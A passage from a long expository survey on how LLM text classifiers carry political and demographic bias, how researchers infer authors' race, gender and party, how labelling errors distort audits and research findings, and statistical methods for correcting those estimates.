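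It is also unclear which errors a left-leaning model should make. It might favour its own side's label and mark too many articles "left", or it might classify centrist articles relative to its own position and mark too many "right". Zhang and colleagues place GPT closer to the left because it recognises left-wing articles better than right-wing ones, yet GPT made the most rightward errors on every topic. They place Gemini closer to the right, yet its errors were the most leftward. In another of their tests, the models wrote neutral summaries of centrist news reports, and Gemini's were slightly closer than the other models' to right-wing coverage of the same events, which is consistent with Gemini's placement.

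These results hint at the second pattern, in which a model labels texts as further from its own side than they are, but the evidence is only four models and a tiny difference between the summaries. Gemini also labelled more articles "centre" than the others did, which could distort the balance of leftward and rightward errors. Going by their wording, Zhang and colleagues may have counted a right-wing article labelled "centre" as a leftward error, but not a left-wing article labelled "centre" as a rightward one. If so, a model that labelled every article "centre" would appear to err only to the left.

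### Telling a model to take a side

Persona prompts give a model a political leaning without any training. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had models answer the Political Compass Test in the role of 200,000 invented people. For each model, they kept the 100 personas whose answers fell furthest into each corner of the compass. The model then took on each of these personas and classified 10,000 posts as hateful or not.

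Adding a persona hardly changed accuracy, which went from 77.4% to an average of 78.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 78.0% to 78.3% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 80.8% to 81.3% for Qwen2.5-32B. The personas differed a little in how readily they flagged posts. Llama 70B labeled 36.7% of posts hateful as a left-libertarian and 31.5% as a right-wing authoritarian. Within the same model, agreement between two personas, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.88 when they came from the same political corner and 0.84 when they came from different corners. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), an earlier study by members of the same team, also concluded from one image-reading model that a persona's ideology plays a fairly minor role.

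Personas agreed less when the posts attacked political groups. Civelli and colleagues compared personas from the far economic left and right on 688 Reddit posts, all hateful according to their reference labels. Kappa for Llama 70B fell to 0.58 between personas with the same ideology and 0.41 between personas with opposing ideologies. The table shows the share of attacks that each persona flagged.

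| Group under attack | Llama 8B, left persona | Llama 8B, right persona | Llama 70B, left persona | Llama 70B, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Left-wingers | 61% | 42% | 61% | 41% |
| Republicans | 51% | 41% | 56% | 68% |
| Right-wingers | 57% | 43% | 63% | 76% |

With a left-wing persona, the small model flagged more posts of every kind, which a platform could largely correct by adjusting its threshold. The large model flagged more of the hate aimed at whichever side its persona belonged to, and no single threshold would fix that. Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern, more weakly. Since all the posts were hateful, the test can't show whether the personas also differ in how often they flag harmless posts.

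This is the clearest case of a political leaning, rather than a body of training text, changing labels in a partisan direction. But the personas are deliberately extreme, and the comparison is between left and right, without the unprompted model. Researchers can't tell from it which of the two the default model resembles, or whether it falls halfway between them.

Models also differ in how much a persona changes their labels. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, compared how well ordinary "censored" models and "uncensored" ones with minimal safety training detect hate speech. The uncensored models were less accurate, at 64.1% against 69.0%, and political personas swayed them more. (The 2025 preprint reported 78.7% for the censored models, so the size of their lead is uncertain.) A model that resists a persona still applies its default standard, which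 may not be even-handed.

Debevc and colleagues gave the same models a political questionnaire and classification tasks. A persona could move Gemma 3 12B from −7.4 (left) to 6.9 (right) on the questionnaire's economic scale. In hate-speech detection, the average probability of "hateful" varied across personas with a standard deviation of at most 0.13. They call this modest, and it is small relative to the questionnaire results, but a shift of that size would noticeably change which posts a platform removes if it removes everything above a fixed probability.

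They also had the models judge whether 30 debate topics expressed a positive or negative sentiment towards their target. Left-wing personas lowered accuracy by 10 points and right-wing ones by 11, compared with 3 for a centrist. A strong political leaning in either direction seems to have made the models worse at the task, perhaps because they gave the persona's opinion of the topic.

### Linking a default leaning to label errors

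The larger Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models lean moderately left-libertarian across many prompt wordings, but the smallest Gemma shows no such consistent leaning. Probes can read political information from the internal representations of several models, but none of these studies shows a model using its own leaning when it labels a post. Induced leanings do affect labels, slightly in RoBERTa and strongly in Llama 3.1 70B when it plays an extreme partisan and judges attacks on political groups. Default leanings have not been shown to affect labels, and a single leaning would not easily explain the errors of ordinary models, which change direction with the dataset and the topic. None of these experiments used the strongest models of December 2026.

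Research still lacks a comparison between how far a model leans and how its errors are distributed. Debevc and colleagues have measured both for eight models and plan to correlate them. With only eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, and models from the same family are not fully independent cases.

A better experiment would start with 20 or more models from different developers. The researcher would measure each model's opinions on one issue or pair of parties, averaged over many wordings, and then have the model label matched pairs of posts. The two posts in each pair would make the same attack, one on a left-wing group and the other on a right-wing group, and a written rule would give both the same label. The skew is the miss rate for attacks on the right minus the miss rate for attacks on the left. If a model misses 18% of the attacks on the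 right and 10% of those on the left, its skew is 8 percentage points. If political leaning affects labeling, models that lean further left should show a larger skew.

Even a strong correlation could arise because the same training text shapes both a model's opinions and its vocabulary. The researcher would therefore also have to change one model's leaning, for example by fine-tuning it on balanced answers to policy questions, without insults or hate speech, until its questionnaire answers no longer lean left or right. A second copy would get the same amount of training on non-political text. If the 8-point skew shrinks only in the first copy, the default leaning was causing at least part of it. If the skew stays at 8 points in both, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in training data with fewer examples of insults against the right.

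## Inferring an author's politics, race or gender

To test whether a classifier treats Black and white authors equally, or Democrats and Republicans, a researcher has to know which group each author belongs to. Posts seldom include that information, so researchers often guess it. Advertisers and political campaigns also guess it, for their own reasons.

### Names, posts and networks

The simplest method is to guess from the author's first name. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, give the example of Leslie. If 77% of the Leslies in a set of records are women, many tools label every Leslie a woman and so mislabel the other 23%.

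To guess race in the United States, the standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a surname with an address:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 0.1% of all Black Americans but only 0.025% of all white Americans. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 0.04% for Black people and 0.015% for white people, so a resident with that surname has a 73% chance of being Black. The calculation assumes that surname and place are unrelated within each racial group, which is false when relatives live near each other.

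Among other methods, the AAE detector uses vocabulary, while Barberá's model estimates a user's political position from the accounts they follow. An LLM can do the task without special training, given an instruction, some posts and perhaps the user's profile biography.

Some attributes are much easier to guess than others. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) tested guesses based only on social-media users' names. The guesses were right about gender for 94% of users, race for 69% and age group for 35%. All three were right for 23% of users, about what independent errors would produce (0.94 × 0.69 × 0.35).

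### Party from ordinary conversation

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested how well two now-old models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, can tell Democrats from Republicans. They used 22,265 arguments by 3,511 people who had stated their party on Debate.org. They also collected comments by 1,992 Reddit users whom other members had mostly upvoted in either r/Conservative or r/democrats, and treated that forum as a sign of the user's party. They removed comments from those two forums and joined each user's comments in any other forum into one text.

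The table gives GPT-4o's macro-F1 scores. Random guessing would score 0.5. The whole-user scores come from a majority vote over only the texts the model was most confident about.

| | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text, any topic | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| One text, non-political topic | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| Whole user, non-political topics | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| Whole user, political topics | 0.750 | 0.829 |

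A single text reveals little about its author, but the model's confidence was somewhat informative. It rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and its score was around 0.5 for the least confident guesses and above 0.8 for the most confident. Part of the gain for whole users comes from pooling several texts. Dropping low-confidence guesses also helped, and this method beat an ordinary majority vote in most comparisons. For non-political texts on Debate.org, it used only 30% of what each user had written. Confidence may be a worse guide when authors defy stereotypes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study built on such authors, reports that six frontier models misjudged age and that their confidence was miscalibrated.

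Some topics labelled "non-political" are fairly political. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 on religion alone, nearly as high as on politics, and did worse on sport, music and fashion. Still, accuracy held up when Lee and colleagues filtered out texts that might contain explicit politics. Words like "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" were associated with confident guesses.

The people in this test were easy cases. The researchers had labeled all of them Democrats or Republicans, and the model had to pick one of the two, so it would have assigned a party even to an independent. The Reddit users were also popular among fellow partisans. Even so, a score of 0.8 with two groups of equal size means that the model assigned about one user in five to the wrong party.

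### A high accuracy from guessing the majority

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 tweets by 1,000 people who had reported their race, gender, politics and other attributes in a survey. In a side test, the researchers asked three models to infer these attributes from single posts. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly declined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered, and was right about race 79% of the time. If groups are unequal in size, however, a model can score well by always giving the same answer.

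But 79% of the authors were white, so always answering "white" would have done equally well. The failure shows up in the recall for each group:

| Author's race | Share of panel | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| White | 79% | 96% |
| Black | 9% | 17% |
| Hispanic | 5% | 22% |
| Mixed, Asian, other | 8% | 0–3% |

Recall averaged about 23% across the six categories, compared with 17% for random guessing. The model did better than always guessing the most common category on gender (69% against 54%) and ideology (35% against 31%), but not on the other attributes.

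More text doesn't necessarily help a model infer an author's traits. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave whole conversations between people and chatbots to Kimi K2.6, a much larger model than the others they used. It did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. Chatbot conversations differ from social-media posts, but here too the model tended to give the most common answers, such as "male" and "native speaker".

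### Who gets misclassified

Lockhart and colleagues compared the guesses of several name-based tools with what 19,924 social-science authors said about themselves. The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of them. It misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men, and it was wrong about 43% of Chinese women compared with 13% of Chinese men. Spelling explains some of the errors on Chinese names. For example, a masculine and a feminine Mandarin name both become "Zhang Wei" in Latin letters, so no tool can tell them apart from the Latin spelling.

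The tool also misgendered all 139 non-binary scholars because it has no non-binary category, a problem that better data can't fix. The error rate for transgender people was 57%, but 92% of those it misgendered were also non-binary. For transgender men, the error rate was only 8%.

The best tool for inferring race misclassified about 14% of scholars overall, but about 55% to 80% of those who were Black, Filipino, Middle Eastern or North African, or who described themselves in some other way. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in which official datasets, some filled in by algorithms, misclassified more than 80% of people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native.

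Surname changes at marriage cause another kind of error. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, checked a version of BISG that also uses first names against voters' self-reported race in six southern states. It correctly classified 65% of Asian men but 55% of Asian women, and 86% of Hispanic men but 79% of Hispanic women. Many of these women had taken the surname of a husband of another race. Among Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and shared it with a man of another race, the method correctly classified 11% using their current surnames and 51% using their earlier ones.

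LLMs lose their apparent advantage over older name-based tools once the people they leave unlabelled are counted. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, gave the names of 19,998 North Carolina voters to three LLMs and several older tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 89% of the voters it labelled, but it labelled only half of those whose category was among its options. On the voters that both labelled, the older tool pyethnicity was right slightly more often. Haiku labelled a quarter of Black voters, so it correctly identified only 17% of all Black voters in the sample. The sample also included 2,000 people, among them American Indian and multiracial voters, whose category none of the tools could return.

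Researchers who infer gender or race from names often keep only the confident guesses. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* found that this disproportionately removes people from Asian countries. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021) found that a confidence threshold inflates the share of white authors, because many Black Americans have names that are also common among white Americans.

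### Audits that use guessed groups

These errors carry over into any audit that relies on the guesses. Suppose a platform's classifier flags 20% of harmless posts by Black authors and 10% of those by white authors. An auditor collects one harmless post from each of 200 Black and 1,800 white authors and guesses their race with a tool that mislabels 40% of the Black authors and 10% of the white ones.

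| Guessed race | Black authors | White authors | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 120 | 180 | 24 + 18 = 42 | 14.0% |
| White | 80 | 1,620 | 16 + 162 = 178 | 10.5% |

The tool is right about 87% of the authors, yet the measured gap is 3.5 points instead of 10. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of the guessed-Black group who are Black (here 40%) and b is the share of the guessed-white group who are white (95.3%). For a small minority, a tends to be low even with a fairly accurate tool, just as precision falls when hateful posts are rare. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, derive the equivalent result for regressions with several groups, where each estimated group effect becomes a weighted mixture of the true ones.

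Pipal and colleagues measured the shrinkage on real outcomes. In their sample, 73% of Black voters and 20% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 53 points. Labels from every tool understated this gap by 36% to 65%.

The formula holds only if the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the outcome. Otherwise, the measured gap can be larger than the true one, or appear where there is none. Suppose the auditor's tool labels authors "Black" if they use certain slang and "white" otherwise, and that 60% of Black authors and 10% of white authors use it. The platform's classifier wrongly flags 20% of harmless posts by slang users and 10% of everyone else's. The true rates are then 16% for Black authors and 11% for white authors, a gap of 5 points. But the auditor would measure 20% and 10%, a gap of 10 points, because the tool groups authors by the same slang that affects the classifier. If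 both groups used the slang equally often, the true gap would be zero and the auditor would still measure 10 points.

In an example from *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018), a bank approves loans for everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. The true approval rates are therefore 70% for group A and 30% for group B, but an auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood finds rates of 100% and 0%.

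Missing labels can also enlarge a gap. White voters in the North Carolina sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but the difference was 10.3 years when calculated from Haiku's labels. The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" were older than average, so those it did label were unusually young. Pipal and colleagues attributed 4.4 of the 6 extra years to which voters Haiku labeled.

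A partial remedy is a method called BIRDiE, which uses the outcome itself to refine each person's racial probabilities. Its best version estimated the Democratic gap to within about one point. BIRDiE assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place. Dasanaike shows that this assumption fails for women who take the surname of a husband of another race, because they also differ politically from other women of their own race. As a result, BIRDiE's estimate of the gender gap in party registration among Asian voters was nearly double the actual gap.

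### An audit of what LLMs recommend

*Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, April 2026) reported that LLMs favour left-leaning authors when they choose which posts to recommend. Three models repeatedly picked 10 posts out of 100. For the Twitter part of the study, two small LLMs, Llama 3.1 8B and a Mistral model, guessed the politics, gender and minority status of 279 authors from their profiles and posts, starting with up to 20 posts and adding more if needed. If their guesses differed, the researchers recorded "unknown".

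Left-leaning authors' share of the recommendations was 9 percentage points above their share of the pool, and right-leaning authors' share was 4.2 points below theirs. But 37% of the pool had unknown politics and 48% had unknown minority status. The researchers checked how often the two small models agreed, which was 79% of the time on average, but this doesn't measure how often the models were right.

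The small models inferred an author's politics from the author's own words, and the recommending models also chose posts by their words. An author who writes openly about politics is easier to label and, since the recommending models preferred polarised posts, more likely to be picked. This could explain why authors with unknown politics lost 5 points. It can't explain why left and right moved in opposite directions unless the small models recognised the two sides by different kinds of post.

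The same team repeated the experiment with the survey respondents whose race Claude had failed to guess, because they considered inferred attributes noisy and potentially circular. When the models saw only the text, left-leaning authors were still over-represented, by 3.8 points, but right-leaning authors now were too, by 2.6 points. Centrists were under-represented by 4.9 points. All three models also under-represented Black authors, by 1.6 to 2.7 points, whereas the April audit had found almost no effect for authors labelled as minorities. The second study is better evidence about left- and right-leaning authors, but it used different tweets, a newer Gemini model and a slightly different comparison, so the guessed labels may not account for all of the difference in results.

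### When the guess is right

One objection to inferring an author's politics, race or gender is that the guess is often wrong. Lockhart and colleagues point out that misgendering hurts people, and that some scholars publish under initials to avoid being assigned a gender. More accurate tools would weaken this objection, except for people who don't fit the tools' categories.

Another objection, the loss of privacy, becomes stronger as the tools improve. Suppose a teacher never mentions politics online, but a program correctly works out from comments about religion and cars that the teacher votes for a party most local parents detest, so the teacher loses control over who knows. Lee and colleagues make this point about privacy-conscious users, and worry that campaigns would use such guesses to tailor messages to individuals.

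The two objections call for different responses. Reporting only group averages helps with the second, as long as nobody keeps the individual guesses, but the averages can still be wrong. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) also treats the validity and the ethics of inferring attributes from names as separate problems. Lockhart and colleagues recommend "critical refusal", which means sometimes deciding not to use the technology at all. They accept name-based guesses when a study concerns perception. For example, a researcher studying whether editors treat authors with East Asian names worse wants to measure the impression a name gives.

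### European law on inferred traits

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and some other traits, unless an exception applies. Gender is not listed, so an inferred gender falls under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

The EU's Court of Justice has read "revealing" broadly. In August 2022, in a Lithuanian case (C-184/20), it held that publishing the name of an official's partner counts as revealing the official's sexual orientation, because readers can deduce it. In July 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority (C-252/21), it added that the prohibition applies regardless of whether the information revealed is correct or the company set out to obtain it. A program that guesses a user's party is a clearer case than either, since its purpose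 is to produce a political opinion. Under this broad reading, many ordinary comments may also come to count as sensitive data as models get better at inferring politics from comments about cars.

Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate, from social and demographic data, which political parties people were likely to favour. One man was offended that it had attributed to him a strong affinity with a particular party, and he sued for €1,000. In May 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held (C-300/21) that people are entitled to compensation for a breach of the GDPR only if it caused them damage, but that the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness.

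The exceptions include explicit consent, research under a law that provides safeguards, and data that the person has "manifestly made public". Writing "proud Green voter" in a public profile probably meets that last condition, but a political opinion that a program infers from someone's public posts about cars probably does not.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned "biometric categorisation" systems that use people's biometric data to infer, among other things, their race, political opinions or sexual orientation. Biometric data come from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as an image of a face. A program that guesses a user's party from a profile photo is therefore banned, but one that guesses it from the wording of posts probably is not. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 support this reading, since they treat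 typing rhythm as biometric but not written text, though they do so under the Act's separate rules on emotion recognition. Someone could still argue that writing style is a behavioural characteristic, and the GDPR applies in either case.

### The case for having group data

Researchers who infer these attributes reply that nobody can detect discrimination without them. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) argues that when group labels are missing, an audit cannot show who benefited, who was harmed, or whether a remedy narrowed the gap it targeted. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* describes Scottish health records in which poor ethnicity data masked a 68% higher Covid-19 risk among White Gypsy/Travellers.

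The law sometimes leaves auditors with few alternatives to inferring race. Chen and colleagues explain that American car-loan companies must not discriminate by race but generally may not require applicants to state theirs. Regulators therefore used BISG, including in a case that led to a $98 million fine, and critics objected that the method overstated the racial gap. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* similarly argues that inference can be necessary, because asking people is more accurate and more ethical but nobody can survey the authors in a large historical archive.

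The reply makes a convincing case for needing group data, but a weaker one for guessing it. Most people who post can be asked which group they belong to. An auditor who can't ask everyone could ask 200 authors from each guessed group, estimate a and b from their answers, and divide the measured gap by a + b − 1. In the example above, dividing 3.5 points by 0.353 recovers the true gap of 10 points. The same answers would show whether the tool's mistakes are related to flagging, in which case the correction fails. The auditor could then delete the individual guesses.

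The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows developers of "high-risk" systems to process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but its list of such systems did not include content moderation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems.

Asking people their politics, race or gender also has limits, mainly for small groups. The survey used in the second recommendation study included 1,000 authors, only 17 of them Asian.

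## What biased labels do to research findings

Even a researcher who knows every author's group can reach a false conclusion if the classifier mislabels the posts. Most studies use the labels to estimate how common a type of post is or how much its frequency differs between groups. Labeling errors distort both estimates, and a researcher who knows the error rates can calculate by how much.

### The share that a study reports

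If p is again the true share of hateful posts, and FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates, a study will report

reported share = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

If p is the true share of posts in a category, false negatives lower the reported share by p × FNR (the false-negative rate), and false positives raise it by (1 − p) × FPR (the false-positive rate). When the two amounts are equal, the reported share is correct even if many individual labels are wrong.

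*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) reports such a case. Three small open models, each with 7 billion parameters, labeled 500 tweets as hate speech or not. According to the reference labels, 43.0% of the tweets were hateful.

| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets wrongly flagged | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |

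For Zephyr, the formula gives 0.43 × 0.684 + 0.57 × 0.239 = 0.430. The model missed 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 of the other 285. A researcher who checked only the total number of tweets flagged as hateful would have thought the model perfect, although it mislabelled more than a quarter of the tweets.

The errors cancel only at this prevalence. If 10% of the posts in another forum were hateful and Zephyr's error rates stayed the same, Zephyr would label 28% of them hateful. The measured difference between the two sets of posts would then be 15 percentage points instead of the true 33. When error rates are the same in both sets, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by 1 − FNR − FPR, which is 0.445 for Zephyr.

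Better labels can even make the total less accurate. When Kotte told Zephyr to reason briefly before answering, its miss rate fell to 20.2%, and the formula implies that the share of other tweets it wrongly flagged also fell, to about 22%. But the reported share rose to 47.0%.

### Missing opponents of abortion

Kotte also had the models label the stance of 280 tweets about abortion from the 2016 dataset by Mohammad and colleagues. In the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets opposed abortion, 16.4% favoured it and 16.1% had no stance. With a plain prompt, Zephyr labelled only 27.9% "against", and Mistral and Qwen 43.9% each. All three used "none" too often, which Kotte calls *neutrality bias*. A study based on these labels would make the debate look much less one-sided than it was.

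Other prompts did not solve the problem. Mistral's share of "against" labels was 37.1% when the prompt described the model as committed to safety and fairness. It was 53.9% when the prompt told the model to reason first, the highest share for any model with any prompt.

The shortfall is far too large to be chance, but a preference for neutral answers may not explain all of it. Ordinary mistakes also reduce the reported share of the largest class. A model that mislabelled 30% of the tweets in every class, with its mistakes split evenly between the two wrong labels, would report 52% "against" without favouring any label. The instructions may also have contributed, since the original annotators had rules for inferring a stance from indirect evidence, while Kotte simply asked the model for the author's stance.

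Kotte points out that the finding is based on one topic, one platform and three small models. The models differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show that safety training caused the bias. Larger models may behave differently.

He advises checking 50 to 100 hand-labelled examples before labelling a whole collection. That is enough to notice that a model wrongly flags 60% of harmless tweets, but not to measure its errors precisely. If a model misses 30% of 50 hateful tweets, for example, the margin of error on that rate is about 13 percentage points.

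### How unequal errors create a finding

*Differential error* is classification error whose rate depends on another variable in the analysis. Suppose that 20% of posts are hateful in both group A and group B, and that the classifier misses 20% of the hateful posts in each. It wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts from group A and 15% of those from group B. The reported shares are

- group A: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20%
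- group B: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 28%

The study finds a gap of 8 percentage points where there is none. With 1,000 posts per group, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the false gap is statistically significant. Collecting a million posts would narrow the margin of error without removing the false gap.

Unequal error rates can also reverse a finding. If only 10% of group B's posts were hateful, the classifier would still label 21.5% of them hateful, so the group that posts half as much hate would appear to post slightly more. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found far larger gaps in false positive rates between tweets in African American English and other tweets than the one in this example.

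In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) give a real example of biased labels changing a finding. They used 448,000 comments from news sites that people had already labelled for toxicity and for whether the comment disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Perspective API's toxicity labels, collected in November 2022, matched the human ones 92% of the time, but it wrongly flagged comments that disclosed an identity more often than other comments. The researchers then ran a regression to see how toxicity relates to identity disclosure and the number of likes. Likes had a small negative effect on toxicity when they used Perspective's labels, but no detectable effect when they used the human labels.

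Classification errors can exaggerate effects as well as hide them, though many researchers assume they can only hide them. In the simplest case, a regression with one explanatory variable, random error does only weaken the estimated effect. Fang and colleagues simulated such a regression with a true slope of 0.50, and adding random error to the variable reduced the estimated slope to 0.29. TeBlunthuis and colleagues explain that in a regression with several explanatory variables, or in a logistic regression, even random error can push an estimate away from zero. Systematic error can push it in any direction.

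The same problem arises with LLMs. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) studied interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. They compared sociologists' labels for 789 of the interviews with labels from GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2. For many of the 19 labels, the models' errors were related to characteristics of the parents, such as refugee status or education. According to the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambitions more often than hosts, and the child's sex made no significant difference. According to GPT-3.5's labels, refugee status made no significant difference, but parents expressed low ambitions more often for sons than for daughters.

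GPT-3.5 agreed with the sociologists on 91% of the individual labels. Small classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels agreed on 97%, and their errors were related to the parents' characteristics for only one of the 19 labels. All three LLMs are now old, and few social-media studies use text like these interviews, which the models received in machine translation.

In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found that Perspective gives German texts significantly higher toxicity scores than texts in other languages. Researchers who compared German and French users by their scores could therefore mistake the classifier's bias for a real difference in how toxic the users' posts are.

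Researchers have long reported how accurate their classifiers are without working out how the errors affect their results. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained text classifiers. Of these, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the errors.

### Choosing a model and prompt to get a result

A researcher who uses an LLM has to choose a model, a prompt and other settings, and different choices produce different errors. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in its title for wrong conclusions that result from these choices, whether or not the researcher meant to mislead.

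One study collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, including stance, ideology and hate speech, and had 18 large language models (LLMs) label the texts with at least five prompts per task. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Each hypothesis was tested with one regression using the human labels and one using each set of LLM labels. The study counted the LLM's conclusion as wrong if only one of the two regressions found a significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

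Labels from GPT-4o, the best model, produced a false difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed and reversed the direction of another 4%. The overall error rate, which averages the two kinds of case, was 31%. The smallest Llama model's overall rate was 50%, hardly better than the 53% for random labels.

Even accurate labels could lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 93% did so half the time. High agreement among human annotators did not predict that LLM labels would be safe to use.

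The 31% needs some qualification. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the LLM's labels give 0.06, the LLM's conclusion counts as wrong, even though the two estimates may be almost identical. Some conclusions would probably also change if a second team of people relabelled the texts. Baumann and colleagues found the most errors near the 0.05 threshold, but errors were also common far from it, and a reversed difference can't be a borderline case. They also removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so the models may do worse on a normal collection. On the other hand, all 18 models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026, and larger models made fewer errors in this test.

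Baumann and colleagues also examined how easily a dishonest researcher could get a desired result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. With only the seven best models, a researcher could still create a false difference for 69.7% of hypotheses and hide 68.1% of the real ones.

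The number of combinations makes these figures less surprising. Eighteen models and five prompts make 90 combinations, and someone who ran 90 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would get at least one false positive 99% of the time. The risk is hard to detect because researchers can try another prompt with almost no effort, and the published paper won't show that they did. Asking the model to reason first and reminding it to be safe are both sensible instructions, yet in Kotte's results for Mistral they moved the share of abortion opponents by 17 points.

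Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts before the analysis and report results from all of them. This makes it harder to pick a convenient result, but it does not help if every model makes the same mistake, as all three of Kotte's models did on abortion.

### Correcting the estimate

If people label a random sample of the posts, researchers can estimate the classifier's errors and remove their effect. Two related methods do this. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* in 2023, and Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced *design-based supervised learning*. Both follow the same steps:

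1. The researcher draws a random sample from the posts in the study and records each post's chance of selection, π. If the sample is 100 posts out of 10,000, π is 0.01.
2. People label the sample. Y is the human label, 1 for "hateful" and 0 for "harmless".
3. Every post in the study, sampled or not, gets a prediction g of its human label. In the basic form of prediction-powered inference, g is simply the classifier's label. In design-based supervised learning, a second model learns to predict the human label from the classifier's label and other information, such as the author's group. The researcher trains this model several times, so that no post's own human label influences its prediction.
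4. The researcher replaces each label with a corrected value, Ỹ = g + (R/π)(Y − g). R is 1 if people labelled the post and 0 if they did not.
5. The regression uses Ỹ in place of the classifier's label.

Every post starts with its prediction, g, and posts in the sample also get a correction, Y − g, multiplied by 1/π because each one represents unsampled posts too. R/π averages 1 over all possible random samples, so the average of Ỹ is g + (Y − g), which is Y. The prediction cancels out, so the method works however biased the classifier is.

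The table applies the simpler method to groups A and B from the earlier example. Each group has 1,000 posts, people label 100 of them, and π is 0.1. For simplicity, the samples contain exactly the expected number of errors.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the classifier flagged | 200 | 280 |
| Missed posts in the sample | 4 | 4 |
| Wrongly flagged posts in the sample | 4 | 12 |
| Correction | 10 × (4 − 4) = 0 | 10 × (4 − 12) = −80 |
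| Corrected number | 200 | 200 |

The false gap disappears. The corrected values are meaningful only as averages, since an individual post that was missed gets 0 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 10 and one that was wrongly flagged gets 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. The method can therefore correct a study's estimates, but moderators can't use it to decide which posts to remove.

The formula corrects labels used as the outcome of a regression. When the label is an explanatory variable, as in a study of whether hateful posts get more likes, researchers need other versions. TeBlunthuis and colleagues built one that handles both cases, and Fang and colleagues list software packages that do the same.

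### The price of a correction

Real samples vary, so the corrected gap between groups A and B has a margin of error of about 10 points. The uncorrected gap has a margin of only 4 points, but it is centered on the wrong value. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues with labels that were 90% accurate, the uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

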